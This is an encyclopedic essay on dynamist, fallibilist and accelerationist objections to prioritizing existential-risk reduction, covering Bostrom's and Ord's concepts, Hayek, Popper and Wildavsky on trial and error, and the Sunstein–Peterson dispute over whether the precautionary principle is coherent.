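# Dynamist and accelerationist objections to minimizing civilizational risk

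## What is being rejected, and by whom

Risk-minimization is the view that lowering the chance of humanity's permanent ruin should override other civilizational goals, including technological progress. Philosophers developed it in the early 2000s, and it is associated with longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Critics of risk-minimization argue that a civilization organized around avoiding catastrophe would give up the open-ended experimentation that solves its problems, and might end up both poorer and less safe. Their ideas go back to Friedrich Hayek's and Karl Popper's work on planning and error in the 1940s. The debate began among philosophers but is now also about policy, because some of the people who build artificial intelligence think it could cause such a catastrophe.

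### Existential risk and existential security

The central term, "existential risk", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defined it as a risk where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". However horrific, a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would count as "endurable", since humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and said the subject would deserve serious attention even at 1 percent.

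Humanity can also survive an existential disaster but lose its potential. In one scenario in the 2002 paper, a religious or ecological movement takes over the world, uses advanced surveillance to secure its government against revolt, and permanently stops technological progress. Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, still includes permanent stagnation alongside extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly lists extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia in *The Precipice* (2020). So the outcome that the critics fear most has been on the risk-minimizers' own list from the start, though Bostrom rated it much less probable than sudden extinction.

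It remains unsettled how large a loss must be to count as "drastic" and what "potential" means. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found it "not completely clear" what the concept means, and compared definitions based on lost potential with those based on lost expected value. The choice of definition matters here because people who disagree about what a good future contains will disagree about which futures are catastrophes.

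Ord calls the goal existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. The requirement that it stay low matters most. *What is existential security*, a forum post that collects Ord's passages on the subject, gives the arithmetic. If humanity cut its risk to 1 percent per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average. Its chance of surviving 100 centuries would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, and its chance of surviving 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000. If the risk instead started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 90 percent. Ord asks for a strict budget of risk, spread over the whole of the future. He regards zero risk as an impossible target whose pursuit could backfire.

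### The expected-value argument

Why should this goal outrank the others? The usual argument multiplies probabilities by stakes.

1. People who will live later matter as much as people alive now.
2. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, far more people will live later than are alive now. Call the value of that future *V*.
3. A catastrophe of probability *p* would destroy all or nearly all of *V*, so the expected value of the future is (1 − *p*)*V*.
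4. An action that lowers *p* by a small amount *d* therefore adds *dV*.
5. An ordinary benefit, worth *B* for certain, is the better choice only if *B* is greater than *dV*, which means only if *d* is smaller than *B*/*V*.
6. *V* is so large that *B*/*V* is minute for any benefit that ordinary policy can deliver. Even slight reductions in existential risk come first.

On modest assumptions, 8 billion people live on Earth at any one time, each lives 80 years, and this continues for a million years. That makes 100 trillion lives. An action that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million then saves 100 million lives in expectation, 100 times as many as a medical programme certain to save a million people. *Existential risk*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes Bostrom as concluding that the utilitarian's duty reduces to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" and that one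 percentage point less risk is worth more than progress arriving ten million years sooner.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that humanity's future lasts a million years. With Ord's constant risk of 1 percent per century, the expected future shrinks to about 10,000 years, or a trillion lives. The one-in-a-million cut in risk is then worth a million lives, the same as the medical programme. The argument is therefore overwhelming only for someone who already expects humanity to reach something like existential security. A critic who doubts that any institution could keep risk low for a million years also has a reason to doubt the size of *V*.

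Most of the critics object to step 4, which assumes that somebody can tell which actions lower *p*. There is no record of past extinctions from which to estimate a change of one in a million, and an action that its supporters believe will lower the risk by that much might raise it by as much. Multiplying by *V* would then make the expected harm as large as the intended benefit.

### The objectors

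Dynamists get their name from a term used by the American writer Virginia Postrel, who in 1998 defended decentralized, open-ended trial and error against the wish for planned outcomes. Fallibilists hold that all knowledge may be wrong and that it grows when people find and correct errors. The best known fallibilist is the physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper. Economists of regulation, such as Robin Hanson, ask what governments would do with the powers that a safety policy gives them. Techno-optimists see technology as the main source of human welfare, and their best-known manifesto is by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote it in 2023. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* counts "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle among the manifesto's targets. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for action against a possible serious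 harm before anyone has proved it.

Effective accelerationists (e/acc), a Silicon Valley movement, want technological and economic change to go faster. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) made a "physics-first" case for it. Beff Jezos is the pen name of the Canadian physicist Guillaume Verdon. The interview *Beff Jezos and effective accelerationism* introduces him as the movement's founder.

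These people disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all, and they do not form a single school. *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, a May 2026 guide from the Cosmos Institute, places the economist Tyler Cowen and Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, among those who believe AI carries real risks. Cowen and Ball object to writing the rules now because, they argue, nobody can forecast the technology and regulations are hard to undo. They want society to address specific harms as they appear, through liability law, standards bodies, disclosure and experiments by individual states. Andreessen's circle and e/acc go much further and treat acceleration as a moral duty. McQue's guide for the American broadcaster NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), likewise describes a range of competing voices rather than two camps.

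Some people are drawn to both sides. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, writes as a scientist who considered becoming an anti-AI activist. He expects that research under present institutions will one day produce "recipes for ruin", simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He guesses that many economists remain unmoved because their training gives them no sense of what undiscovered physics and chemistry might make possible, much as scientists tend to misjudge questions of scarcity. If he is right, part of the dispute comes from professional training, and more argument may not resolve it.

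### Four kinds of objection

Within a couple of pages, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* mixes several different complaints. It holds that complex societies are too chaotic to control, that central control is vulnerable to corruption at the top, that a static civilization is headed for disaster, and that intelligence need not stay in biological bodies. Each claim could be true even if the others were false. The claims are also in tension. Jezos and bayeslord treat prediction by regulators as close to hopeless, yet they confidently forecast that evolution will favour higher and conscious forms of intelligence.

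Cowen and Ball's main complaint is that nobody can foresee which inventions will prove dangerous, so a policy built on forecasts will mostly stop the wrong things. This is a strong objection to detailed rules for machines that do not exist yet, but it hardly applies to asteroids. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body a kilometre or more across strikes the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and astronomers can catalogue such bodies without any theory of future technology. Ignorance is also not always a reason to go ahead, because failing to foresee a danger does not make people safer from it. Nielsen points out that it would once have seemed absurd that two inert lumps of material, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together in the right way.

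**Institutions.** A critic may accept that the danger is real and still think the institutions meant to reduce it would be worse. Hanson, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, worries that a world government might rot, commit "civilizational suicide" or forbid the settlement of space. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib make a milder, academic version of the objection in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), arguing that markets under democratic government are the best means of steering even a future full of advanced AI and space colonies. Their example is Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industrial capitalism pushed wages down and concentrated power, but wrongly predicted a crisis that only a new kind of society could resolve. Growth, elections and the welfare state dealt with these problems instead, in ways nobody could have planned.

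Goldstein and Salib deny that this is a case for complacency, and they accept that institutions may need radical changes, for instance to cope with AI voters that anyone can copy. But the analogy is limited, because low wages in 1850 left survivors who had time to correct the problem. Bostrom observed in 2002 that people learned to manage hazards by trial and error, through disasters that were "mere ripples" for the species as a whole. The past mistakes of liberal institutions were recoverable, so their record is little evidence of how they would handle an unrecoverable one.

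**The balance of risks.** This objection holds that stagnation also kills people. Andreessen's manifesto describes deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been delayed, as a form of murder. The objection includes two claims, which the expected-value argument treats very differently. The first is that people die when cures arrive late. Saving those lives is one of the ordinary benefits, *B*, which a large enough *V* outweighs. The second is that a civilization that stops inventing may be more likely to die out, because it will be unable to stop an asteroid or plague that a richer one could have stopped. This claim is about *p* itself. Anyone who makes it has accepted the risk-minimizer's goal and is arguing about how to reach it, so the disagreement depends on estimates of *p*.

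Some objectors would not change their minds even if every risk estimate went against them, because they care about something other than human survival. For dynamists it may be the freedom to experiment. For e/acc it is the growth of intelligence, and the *Notes* state that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk refers to Earth-originating intelligent life rather than human beings, so a world of flourishing machine minds with no people in it need not count as an existential catastrophe under it. Most people would call that world a catastrophe, and better risk estimates would not resolve the disagreement.

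### Targeted risk reduction and general stasis

Targeted risk reduction means measures against a named danger that leave other research and invention free. For example, a town worried about carbon monoxide leaks from gas boilers can require an alarm in every house with a boiler and a yearly inspection of the flue. General stasis is a condition in which authorities block, slow or demand permission for new technology as such. The town would bring this about for household technology if it banned the sale of any new appliance until a board was satisfied that it was harmless. The board would have delayed the carbon monoxide alarm when it was new, as well as the electric heat pump, which burns nothing and so cannot leak the gas.

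Someone could accept everything that Hayek, Popper and Postrel wrote against the appliance board and still buy the alarm. At least one of the critics draws a similar line. Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, attacks the proposal that humanity, once reasonably safe, should hold off irreversible changes for a long time while it works out what it values. He fears that such a regime would never end, because people would grow used to it and small groups could veto its abolition. He objects to holding off change wholesale, but allows that it might be possible to slow change in a few limited areas for limited times.

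Some measures are harder to classify. A boiler does one job, but AI, like electricity, has many uses, so a limit on it affects most of the research that uses it. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in a 1955 essay, which Nielsen quotes at length, that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". Nielsen adds that some recipes for ruin might be so hard to defend against that the only protection would be to suppress the branches of science that lead to them. Such a measure would still target a named danger, but it would also block a great deal of other knowledge. The 2026 letter on pacing, the deliberate control of how fast the most capable AI systems develop, raises the same problem of classification.

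We should therefore ask whether each objection counts against reducing specific dangers or only against freezing technology in general. A critic can also argue that reducing specific dangers leads to a general freeze. For example, an agency set up to inspect boilers might gain a budget, then a wider remit, and eventually control all appliances. This argument needs separate evidence about how institutions behave over time.

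## Scattered knowledge and trial and error: Hayek, Popper and Wildavsky, 1945 to 1988

Critics who doubt that anyone can tell which policies lower the risk of catastrophe draw on arguments older than the idea of existential risk. Those arguments were mainly about societies that survive their mistakes. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners can never gather the knowledge they need. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict discoveries, and that reformers should make changes small enough to correct. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied similar ideas to safety policy in the 1970s and 1980s, when Americans were arguing about nuclear reactors and industrial chemicals.

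### What a planner cannot know

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody can ever have the complete list of a country's resources, techniques and preferences that would let economists calculate the best use of everything. This is known as the knowledge problem. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. They cannot usefully send such facts to a central office as statistics, because the statisticians would have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

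Hayek's answer was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn from prices the little he needs to know about the rest of the world. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. They buy more of the substitutes, whose prices then rise, and people who have never heard of the mine start to economize on those too, without anyone ordering them to.

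In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek extended the argument to skills, habits, tools and institutions. People inherit these from earlier generations, which gradually dropped whatever worked less well, and use them successfully without being able to explain why they work. Philosophers call much of this tacit knowledge. A planner cannot collect it because the people who have it cannot put it into words.

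In the same book, Hayek argued that freedom matters most where nobody can foresee the results. If authorities knew in advance which experiments would turn out well, they could forbid the others and lose very little. Because they do not know, a government that permits only what it expects to be beneficial also prevents discoveries that nobody expected. A freedom that one person in a million uses may therefore matter more to society than one that everyone uses. Hayek also imagined a society that allowed only what the best accepted knowledge endorsed. Its people might learn to predict the result of everything they did, which would leave them no occasion to learn anything else and result in general stasis.

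Hayek left room for rules like the one requiring carbon monoxide alarms. He accepted coercion through known general rules because people can allow for them in their plans. He objected to giving one agency the exclusive right to stop others from trying something. He conceded that well-chosen experts may hold the best scientific knowledge, though he added that someone must choose them. Scientists can establish that carbon monoxide kills, but keeping it out of a particular house cheaply takes local knowledge, which is a reason to set a limit on the gas and leave the method to the householder.

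Prices are also a poor guide to the largest dangers. Manufacturers economize on tin because they pay for it. A company whose product had a small chance of killing everyone would pay nothing for that chance, since nobody would be left to sue it and no insurer could cover the loss. Thousands of people making separate decisions based on market prices could then ignore the danger entirely. Economists who later used Hayek's ideas to argue against AI rules have the same problem.

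### Why nobody can forecast discoveries

Popper began *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and *The Poverty of Historicism* while teaching in New Zealand, and described them as his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Both attack historicism, his name for the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to foretell its course. In a 1957 preface to the second of these works, he announced that he had since found a strictly logical refutation. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out how it begins:

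1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper went on to conclude that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, so historicists are attempting something impossible.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. For example, a physicist in 1890 who wanted to predict what the theory of relativity would contain would have had to state the theory, and would then have discovered it instead of predicting it. Popper argued more generally that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

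Much can still be predicted. Forecasters can sometimes tell that an invention is likely without knowing how it will work. After German chemists split the uranium atom in 1938, physicists soon saw that a bomb might be possible, years before anybody knew how to build one. Popper also accepted conditional predictions, such as an engineer's warning that a brick wall will fall in a strong earthquake. His proof is a strong objection to a fifty-year plan for technology, but hardly any objection to a safety measure that relies on known facts. It also means optimists cannot predict that somebody will find a remedy in time. David Deutsch later extended the argument to precaution.

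Reformers who cannot foresee all the results of their actions need a way to discover them. Popper's "piecemeal social engineer" changes one institution at a time, for example by introducing unemployment insurance, then compares the results with expectations and makes corrections. The utopian engineer remakes a whole society from a blueprint. So much changes at once that nobody can tell which measure caused which failure, and rulers committed to the plan tend to silence people who complain. Ezeugwu (2020) argues that piecemeal engineering fits easily into existing political arrangements, because parliamentary committees can monitor policies as officials carry them out and report what constituents think of the effects.

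Popper wanted reformers to fight the worst existing evils instead of pursuing an ideal society, which allows plenty of measures against specific dangers. His advice is hard to use in defence of very rapid change, because a technology that transformed every industry within a few years would alter as much at once as a utopian blueprint, and it would be just as hard to trace what had gone wrong.

### Trial without error

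In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gases. The accident seemed to refute Wildavsky's recent argument that trying to avoid all risk is the most dangerous course of all. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) replied that opponents of nuclear power wanted to replace trial and error with a rule of no trials without guarantees against error. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers make later ones safer by finding out what went wrong, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected.

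The letter makes two further points about minimizing risk. First, to show that a technology will never do harm, its developers must rule out one hypothetical accident after another, which small firms cannot afford. A few large organizations then run everything, and because they all respond to trouble in the same way, an unexpected failure does more damage. Second, a proper risk assessment already gives more weight to worse outcomes, so anyone who adds "let's be conservative" at the end counts their awfulness twice.

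Wildavsky also anticipated the expected-value argument more than twenty years before Bostrom's paper. He complained that if policymakers treat the future as a constituency, even one person's preference, "extended forever", acquires infinite value, so the future always outweighs the present. He wanted each generation to leave the next one richer and let it decide how much to spend on safety. This is a reasonable reply to proposals for heavy spending now to prevent every small future harm, but it does not answer a warning about extinction, because there would be no next generation to inherit the wealth or make the choice.

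Wildavsky's 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*, contrasts two strategies. Under anticipation, a central body tries to predict and prevent dangers, as when a regulator forbids the sale of a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, and Wildavsky's example is a drug industry that can develop treatments for new diseases. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy, since people cannot know which of many imagined dangers will prove real. In the chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience*, he allowed an exception only when people know what will happen, when it will happen, how to prevent it and how much to do, and then act on that knowledge. A carbon monoxide alarm meets these conditions well enough, though hardly any rule for a machine not yet invented could.

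Some of the book's evidence comes from ecology. Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, an essay that quotes the book at length, describes how the book uses C. S. Holling's finding that populations in harsh, variable climates absorb shocks better than populations in stable ones. The analogy is weak support for a human policy, because natural selection makes populations hardier through the deaths of many of their members. The engineering evidence is more relevant. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, Nichols and Wildavsky argued that every safety device added to a reactor interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes in ways that create new threats. That is a good reason to test safety measures as sceptically as the machines themselves, but it does not show that a plant with fewer devices would be safer.

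### Richer is safer

Resilience takes resources, so Wildavsky regarded economic growth as a safety measure. Wildavsky (1980), in *Richer is Safer*, wrote that between 1870 and 1970 every increase in wealth, "except possibly at the highest levels", came with an increase in safety from accident and disease. A 1981 article with the same title added British figures showing that people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. *Searching for Safety* compares the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, in 1972, which by Wildavsky's count killed tens of thousands. Most estimates for Managua are lower, between about 4,000 and 11,000, but still far above the roughly 65 deaths in Los Angeles.

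In the United States, annual deaths fell from about 1,622 per 100,000 people at the start of the twentieth century to 840 in 2003, according to a table in an article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky for Econlib, an online economics library. Infant deaths fell from 140 per 1,000 births in 1900 to 7 in 2002.

It is harder to say how much of this came from wealth and how much from anticipation. Californian governments had required earthquake-resistant construction since the 1930s, and cities built sewers and treated their water to prevent disease. Illness also makes people poor, which explains some of the link between low income and early death. Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, accepted that wealth had made people safer on average but doubted that a little more wealth always makes people safer in a country that is already rich. He pointed out that people in Utah lived much longer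 than those in wealthier Nevada.

In a much-quoted comparison, the writer Peter Huber calculated that a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The Mackinac Center's *Life Expectancy and Economic Development* gives the basis, a study of American counties in which 20 percent more income went with 1 percent lower mortality. At that rate, 15 percent more income means about 0.75 percent lower mortality. If 400 in every 100,000 men of that age die each year, that is 3 fewer deaths, the same as the Econlib article's figure for deaths at work in manufacturing per 100,000. The comparison is impressive mainly because factories had become so safe. The effect of income is small, and it would look even smaller next to a danger that killed many people.

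Later economists put a dollar figure on this idea. The costs of a regulation lower people's incomes, and people with less money spend less on their own health and safety. In *Death by Regulation*, Broughel and Viscusi (2017) described two ways to estimate how large a loss leads to one death. Researchers can observe how mortality changes with income, or they can derive the figure from theory. For the theoretical estimate, suppose people spend 10 cents of each extra dollar on their own safety, and every $10 million of that spending saves one life. A loss of $100 million then cuts safety spending by $10 million, so one person dies. In *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, Broughel and Viscusi (2021) estimated that the loss leading to one death was between $83.1 million and $133.8 million for 2019, with a midpoint of $108.5 million.

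At the midpoint, a regulation that costs $1 billion leads to about 9 deaths through lost income, so it saves lives on balance only if it prevents more deaths than that. Safety work can also kill people directly. Viscusi and Zeckhauser noted that cleaning up a single toxic waste site may take thousands of hours of labour with heavy machinery, for a minimal reduction in risk.

By the same figure, "richer is safer" is no objection to paying for a measure against extinction if somebody can identify one that works, a conclusion Wildavsky's followers may not welcome. A measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves, in expectation, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, even without counting future generations. It could cost about $870 billion before the lost income killed as many people as the measure saved. The true limit would be lower, since the estimate is for the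 United States and a smaller loss causes a death in a poor country.

A general freeze on technology would cost far more. The American economy was roughly $20 trillion in 2019. If a freeze left an economy of that size 10 percent smaller than it would have been, the loss would be $2 trillion a year, or about 18,000 lives a year at the same rate. To save as many people as it killed in a population of 330 million, the freeze would have to lower each person's yearly risk of dying in a catastrophe by about 1 in 18,000. Someone who agrees with Bostrom that the total risk is at least 25 percent might think that possible. Judging whether a freeze is worth the expense therefore also requires an estimate of the risk itself.

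### Errors too large to learn from

Trial and error works when people survive the error and notice it in time. Popper wrote in *The Poverty of Historicism* that it is very hard to learn from very big mistakes, and in *The Open Society* he recommended piecemeal reforms partly because they do little damage if they go wrong. But he was writing about political mistakes, which are hard to learn from because their causes are hard to separate and critics are afraid to speak, and was not discussing mistakes that leave nobody alive to learn from them.

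Hayek admitted that freedom involves "the possibility of serious failure or relapse even for the majority" and that a net gain is only highly probable. He expected societies to improve because groups with worse practices decline and others copy the successful ones. This requires several groups that can fail independently. If one group's experiment destroyed them all, nobody would be left to copy the groups that had declined to try it.

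People may also notice an error very late. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as safe refrigerants around 1930. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, two years after British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The first warning came from theory, before anyone had observed the damage, so trial and error alone would have given it later. The remedy restricted a named family of chemicals and left industry free to invent others.

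Wildavsky allowed more anticipation than his reputation suggests. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that people would need to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover" if the world were so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky said that leaving everything to resilience would overload it, and that society should guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. He would even have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry, because he preferred to spread risks across several technologies. The five conditions in his 1988 chapter leave less room for anticipation, since they all concern what people know and whether they act on it, and none concerns the size of the possible harm.

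Katzman recommended anticipation for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and thought that a general capacity to respond might be the better investment for unfamiliar ones. The hardest case is an unfamiliar technology whose failure would be catastrophic, because people know too little to anticipate the failure well and could not recover from it afterwards. Wildavsky and Weiner had recognized ten years earlier that a society can omit a precaution that would have saved it, or use up its resources preparing for disasters that never come, since the number of imaginable disasters has no limit. Wildavsky's advice to cover the most likely or most dangerous evils does not resolve this dilemma, because the most likely evil is seldom the most dangerous one. A government that can afford either flood defences or protection against an improbable plague that would kill everyone still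 has to decide how much to discount the plague for being improbable.

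## Is the precautionary principle incoherent? The dispute from 1992 to 2017

Wildavsky argued that too much precaution is expensive and makes people less safe. In the 2000s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the Swedish philosopher Martin Peterson raised a more basic objection. They argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent because it contradicts itself or conflicts with other rules of rational choice, so nobody could follow it, however much they spent. Whether they were right depends largely on which version of the principle they meant.

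### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle comes from West German environmental policy, where officials called it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. *Vorsorge* means care or provision for the future as well as precaution. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, still defines the principle as both preventing damage when knowledge of it is incomplete and conserving water, soil and air for later generations. The essay collection *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994) traces the idea to a German legal tradition of good household management in the 1930s.

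In 1992 governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro agreed on the best-known international version of the precautionary principle, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective action. This is a weak version because a government may still decline a measure that would cost more than it is worth.

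The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which environmentalists, scientists and lawyers drew up at a meeting in Wisconsin, goes further. It covers "all human endeavors" and any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. It calls for precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established" and puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The participants did not specify what the proponent has to prove. This matters because many manufacturers could show that a new solvent is safer than the old one, but none could show that it will never hurt anyone.

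Strong versions of the precautionary principle require evidence that a risky activity will not cause harm before it can proceed. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate committee that governments should prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Applying this rule to every invention would bring about general stasis.

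The history does not support the claim in Andreessen's manifesto that people invented the precautionary principle to prevent civilian nuclear power. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, finds the *Vorsorgeprinzip* in German clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s, and the encyclopedia entry *Precautionary Principle* dates it to air pollution legislation from 1976. Much of that pollution came from coal, the main alternative to nuclear power. West Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959 did require *Vorsorge* (precaution) against damage from reactors, but parliament passed the act partly to promote nuclear energy. In a 1978 case about a planned reactor at Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court held that citizens must accept the small risk that remains after such precautions, because demanding absolute certainty would rule out almost any use of technology.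 Opponents of nuclear power did appeal to precaution later, so Andreessen's claim describes how people have used the principle better than it describes the principle's origin.

### Risks on every side

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepted the weak versions. He thought them obvious but worth stating, because private groups sometimes demand unambiguous evidence of harm before they will accept regulation. He was attacking a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, called the principle in its strongest forms "literally incoherent". The argument has four steps:

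1. The strong rule forbids any course of action that might do serious harm, unless somebody can show that it will not.
2. Regulating is a course of action, and so is leaving things alone.
3. In nearly every real dispute, both might do serious harm.
4. The rule therefore forbids both, and everything in between.

For example, a drug agency that requires years of testing protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die while effective drugs are still being tested. A ban on asbestos leads builders to use substitutes, some of which also cause cancer.

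Sunstein's arsenic example shows how little it takes to trigger the strong rule. In 2001 American regulators were deciding whether to cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Sunstein estimated that the lower limit would save between 5 and 112 lives a year and cost more than $200 million a year. At Broughel and Viscusi's midpoint, losing that much income would lead to about two deaths, so the lower limit looks worthwhile even if it saves only five lives a year. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the expense might close some water companies and leave people to dig private wells containing far more arsenic. Nobody could rule this out, so the strong rule forbids the lower limit, and it also forbids the higher one because the additional arsenic might kill people.

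A defender could object to step 2 on the common view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The rule would then apply to manufacturers but not to the governments that restrain them. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), supports the principle but rejects this defence. A government that bans a chemical is also acting, and if the ban hurts people, the government has harmed them.

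Sunstein argues that many people think the rule gives guidance because they see only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they worry more about a new drug's side effects than about missing a cure. Many believe that nature is benign. They judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, which is why air crashes worry them more than heat waves. They forget how unlikely a vivid worst case is, and when they concentrate on one problem, they overlook the remedy's effects elsewhere. Different societies also notice different dangers. For example, European governments were stricter than the American government about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease in donated blood.

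These habits can also make people less cautious than they should be. Nobody can recall a human extinction, so people who judge by examples will probably underrate the risk of one. Sunstein himself wanted much stronger action on tobacco and global warming, and he proposed a separate rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

### Peterson's theorem

The rule that Sunstein attacked takes almost no account of how likely a harm is. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), Peterson examined milder rules, under which likelihood matters. He imagined people who cannot assign exact probabilities but can judge that one outcome is more likely than another. Some outcomes are "fatal", meaning so bad that people ought to avoid them even if they give up enormous benefits. Peterson proved that such people cannot satisfy all four of the following conditions, which Boyer-Kassem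 (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out:

1. Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people prefer the safer act. This applies only when the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
2. Trade-offs, which Peterson called the Archimedean condition: if a good ordinary outcome becomes less likely and a worse ordinary outcome more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for the change.
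3. Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people do not prefer the other.
4. Order: people can rank all the acts, and if they rank A above B and B above C, they rank A above C.

Numbers make the conflict easier to see, though Peterson's argument does not need them. Suppose a ministry is comparing two pesticides. The first has a 50 percent chance of producing an excellent harvest, a 45 percent chance of an ordinary one and a 5 percent chance of causing mass poisoning. For the second, the chances are 40, 56 and 4 percent. The second pesticide is safer but gives worse harvests. Under condition 2, some reduction in the chance of poisoning exactly makes up for the worse harvests. If that reduction is the one from 5 percent to 4, the ministry should be indifferent between the pesticides. But if 5 percent is sufficiently more than 4, condition 1 contradicts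 this by requiring the ministry to prefer the second.

Boyer-Kassem accepted that Peterson's proof is valid but disputed its assumptions. His most important objection is that anyone who thinks no harvest could make up for a mass poisoning has already rejected condition 2. If so, Peterson derived a contradiction because he combined a precautionary view with its denial.

Boyer-Kassem also argued that Peterson stated condition 1 badly, since it compares only the likeliest fatal possibility for each act. In his example, a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant can try one of two methods. Suppose the first would kill the team in one situation, which has a 20 percent chance of arising, and the second in any of five other situations, each with a 6 percent chance. Peterson's condition compares 20 percent with 6 and favours the second method, although its total chance of killing the team is 30 percent.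 Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that the theorem requires a complete list of possible outcomes, while many defenders want the principle mainly for surprises, such as the damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer.

Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that he could answer each objection, and Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, maintained the objections. Later results favour Peterson on the main point. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved more theorems of this kind. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, avoided the problem of the repair team by comparing the total chance of catastrophe under each act. He also did not assume that people can rank every outcome or compare every likelihood. The contradiction remains if people would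 accept a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe for ordinary benefits in even one pair of options.

A defender can escape only by saying that no ordinary benefit is ever worth such an increase. Hardly anyone believes this about dams or chemical plants. Some people may believe it about extinction, but the usual argument for risk-minimization does not require it. Bostrom multiplies probabilities by stakes, which is trade-off reasoning in which one of the stakes is very large, so Peterson's theorem does not affect his argument.

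Stewart also describes a two-step rule that keeps some precaution. Decision makers first discard any option that is not the best on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities. From the rest, they choose the option with the highest expected value on its least favourable estimate. Suppose experts put the chance of a disaster somewhere between 0 and 10 percent, and the options have these values:

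| Option | No disaster | Disaster | Expected value at 0 percent | Expected value at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the product | 10 | −100 | 10 | −1 |
| Launch it with safeguards | 6 | −4 | 6 | 5 |
| Ban it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The decision makers first eliminate the ban because it is never the best option. Of the other two options, they choose the launch with safeguards because its least favourable estimate is higher (5 against −1). If they had looked only at the worst possible outcomes, they would have banned the product.

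### Precautions that pass their own test

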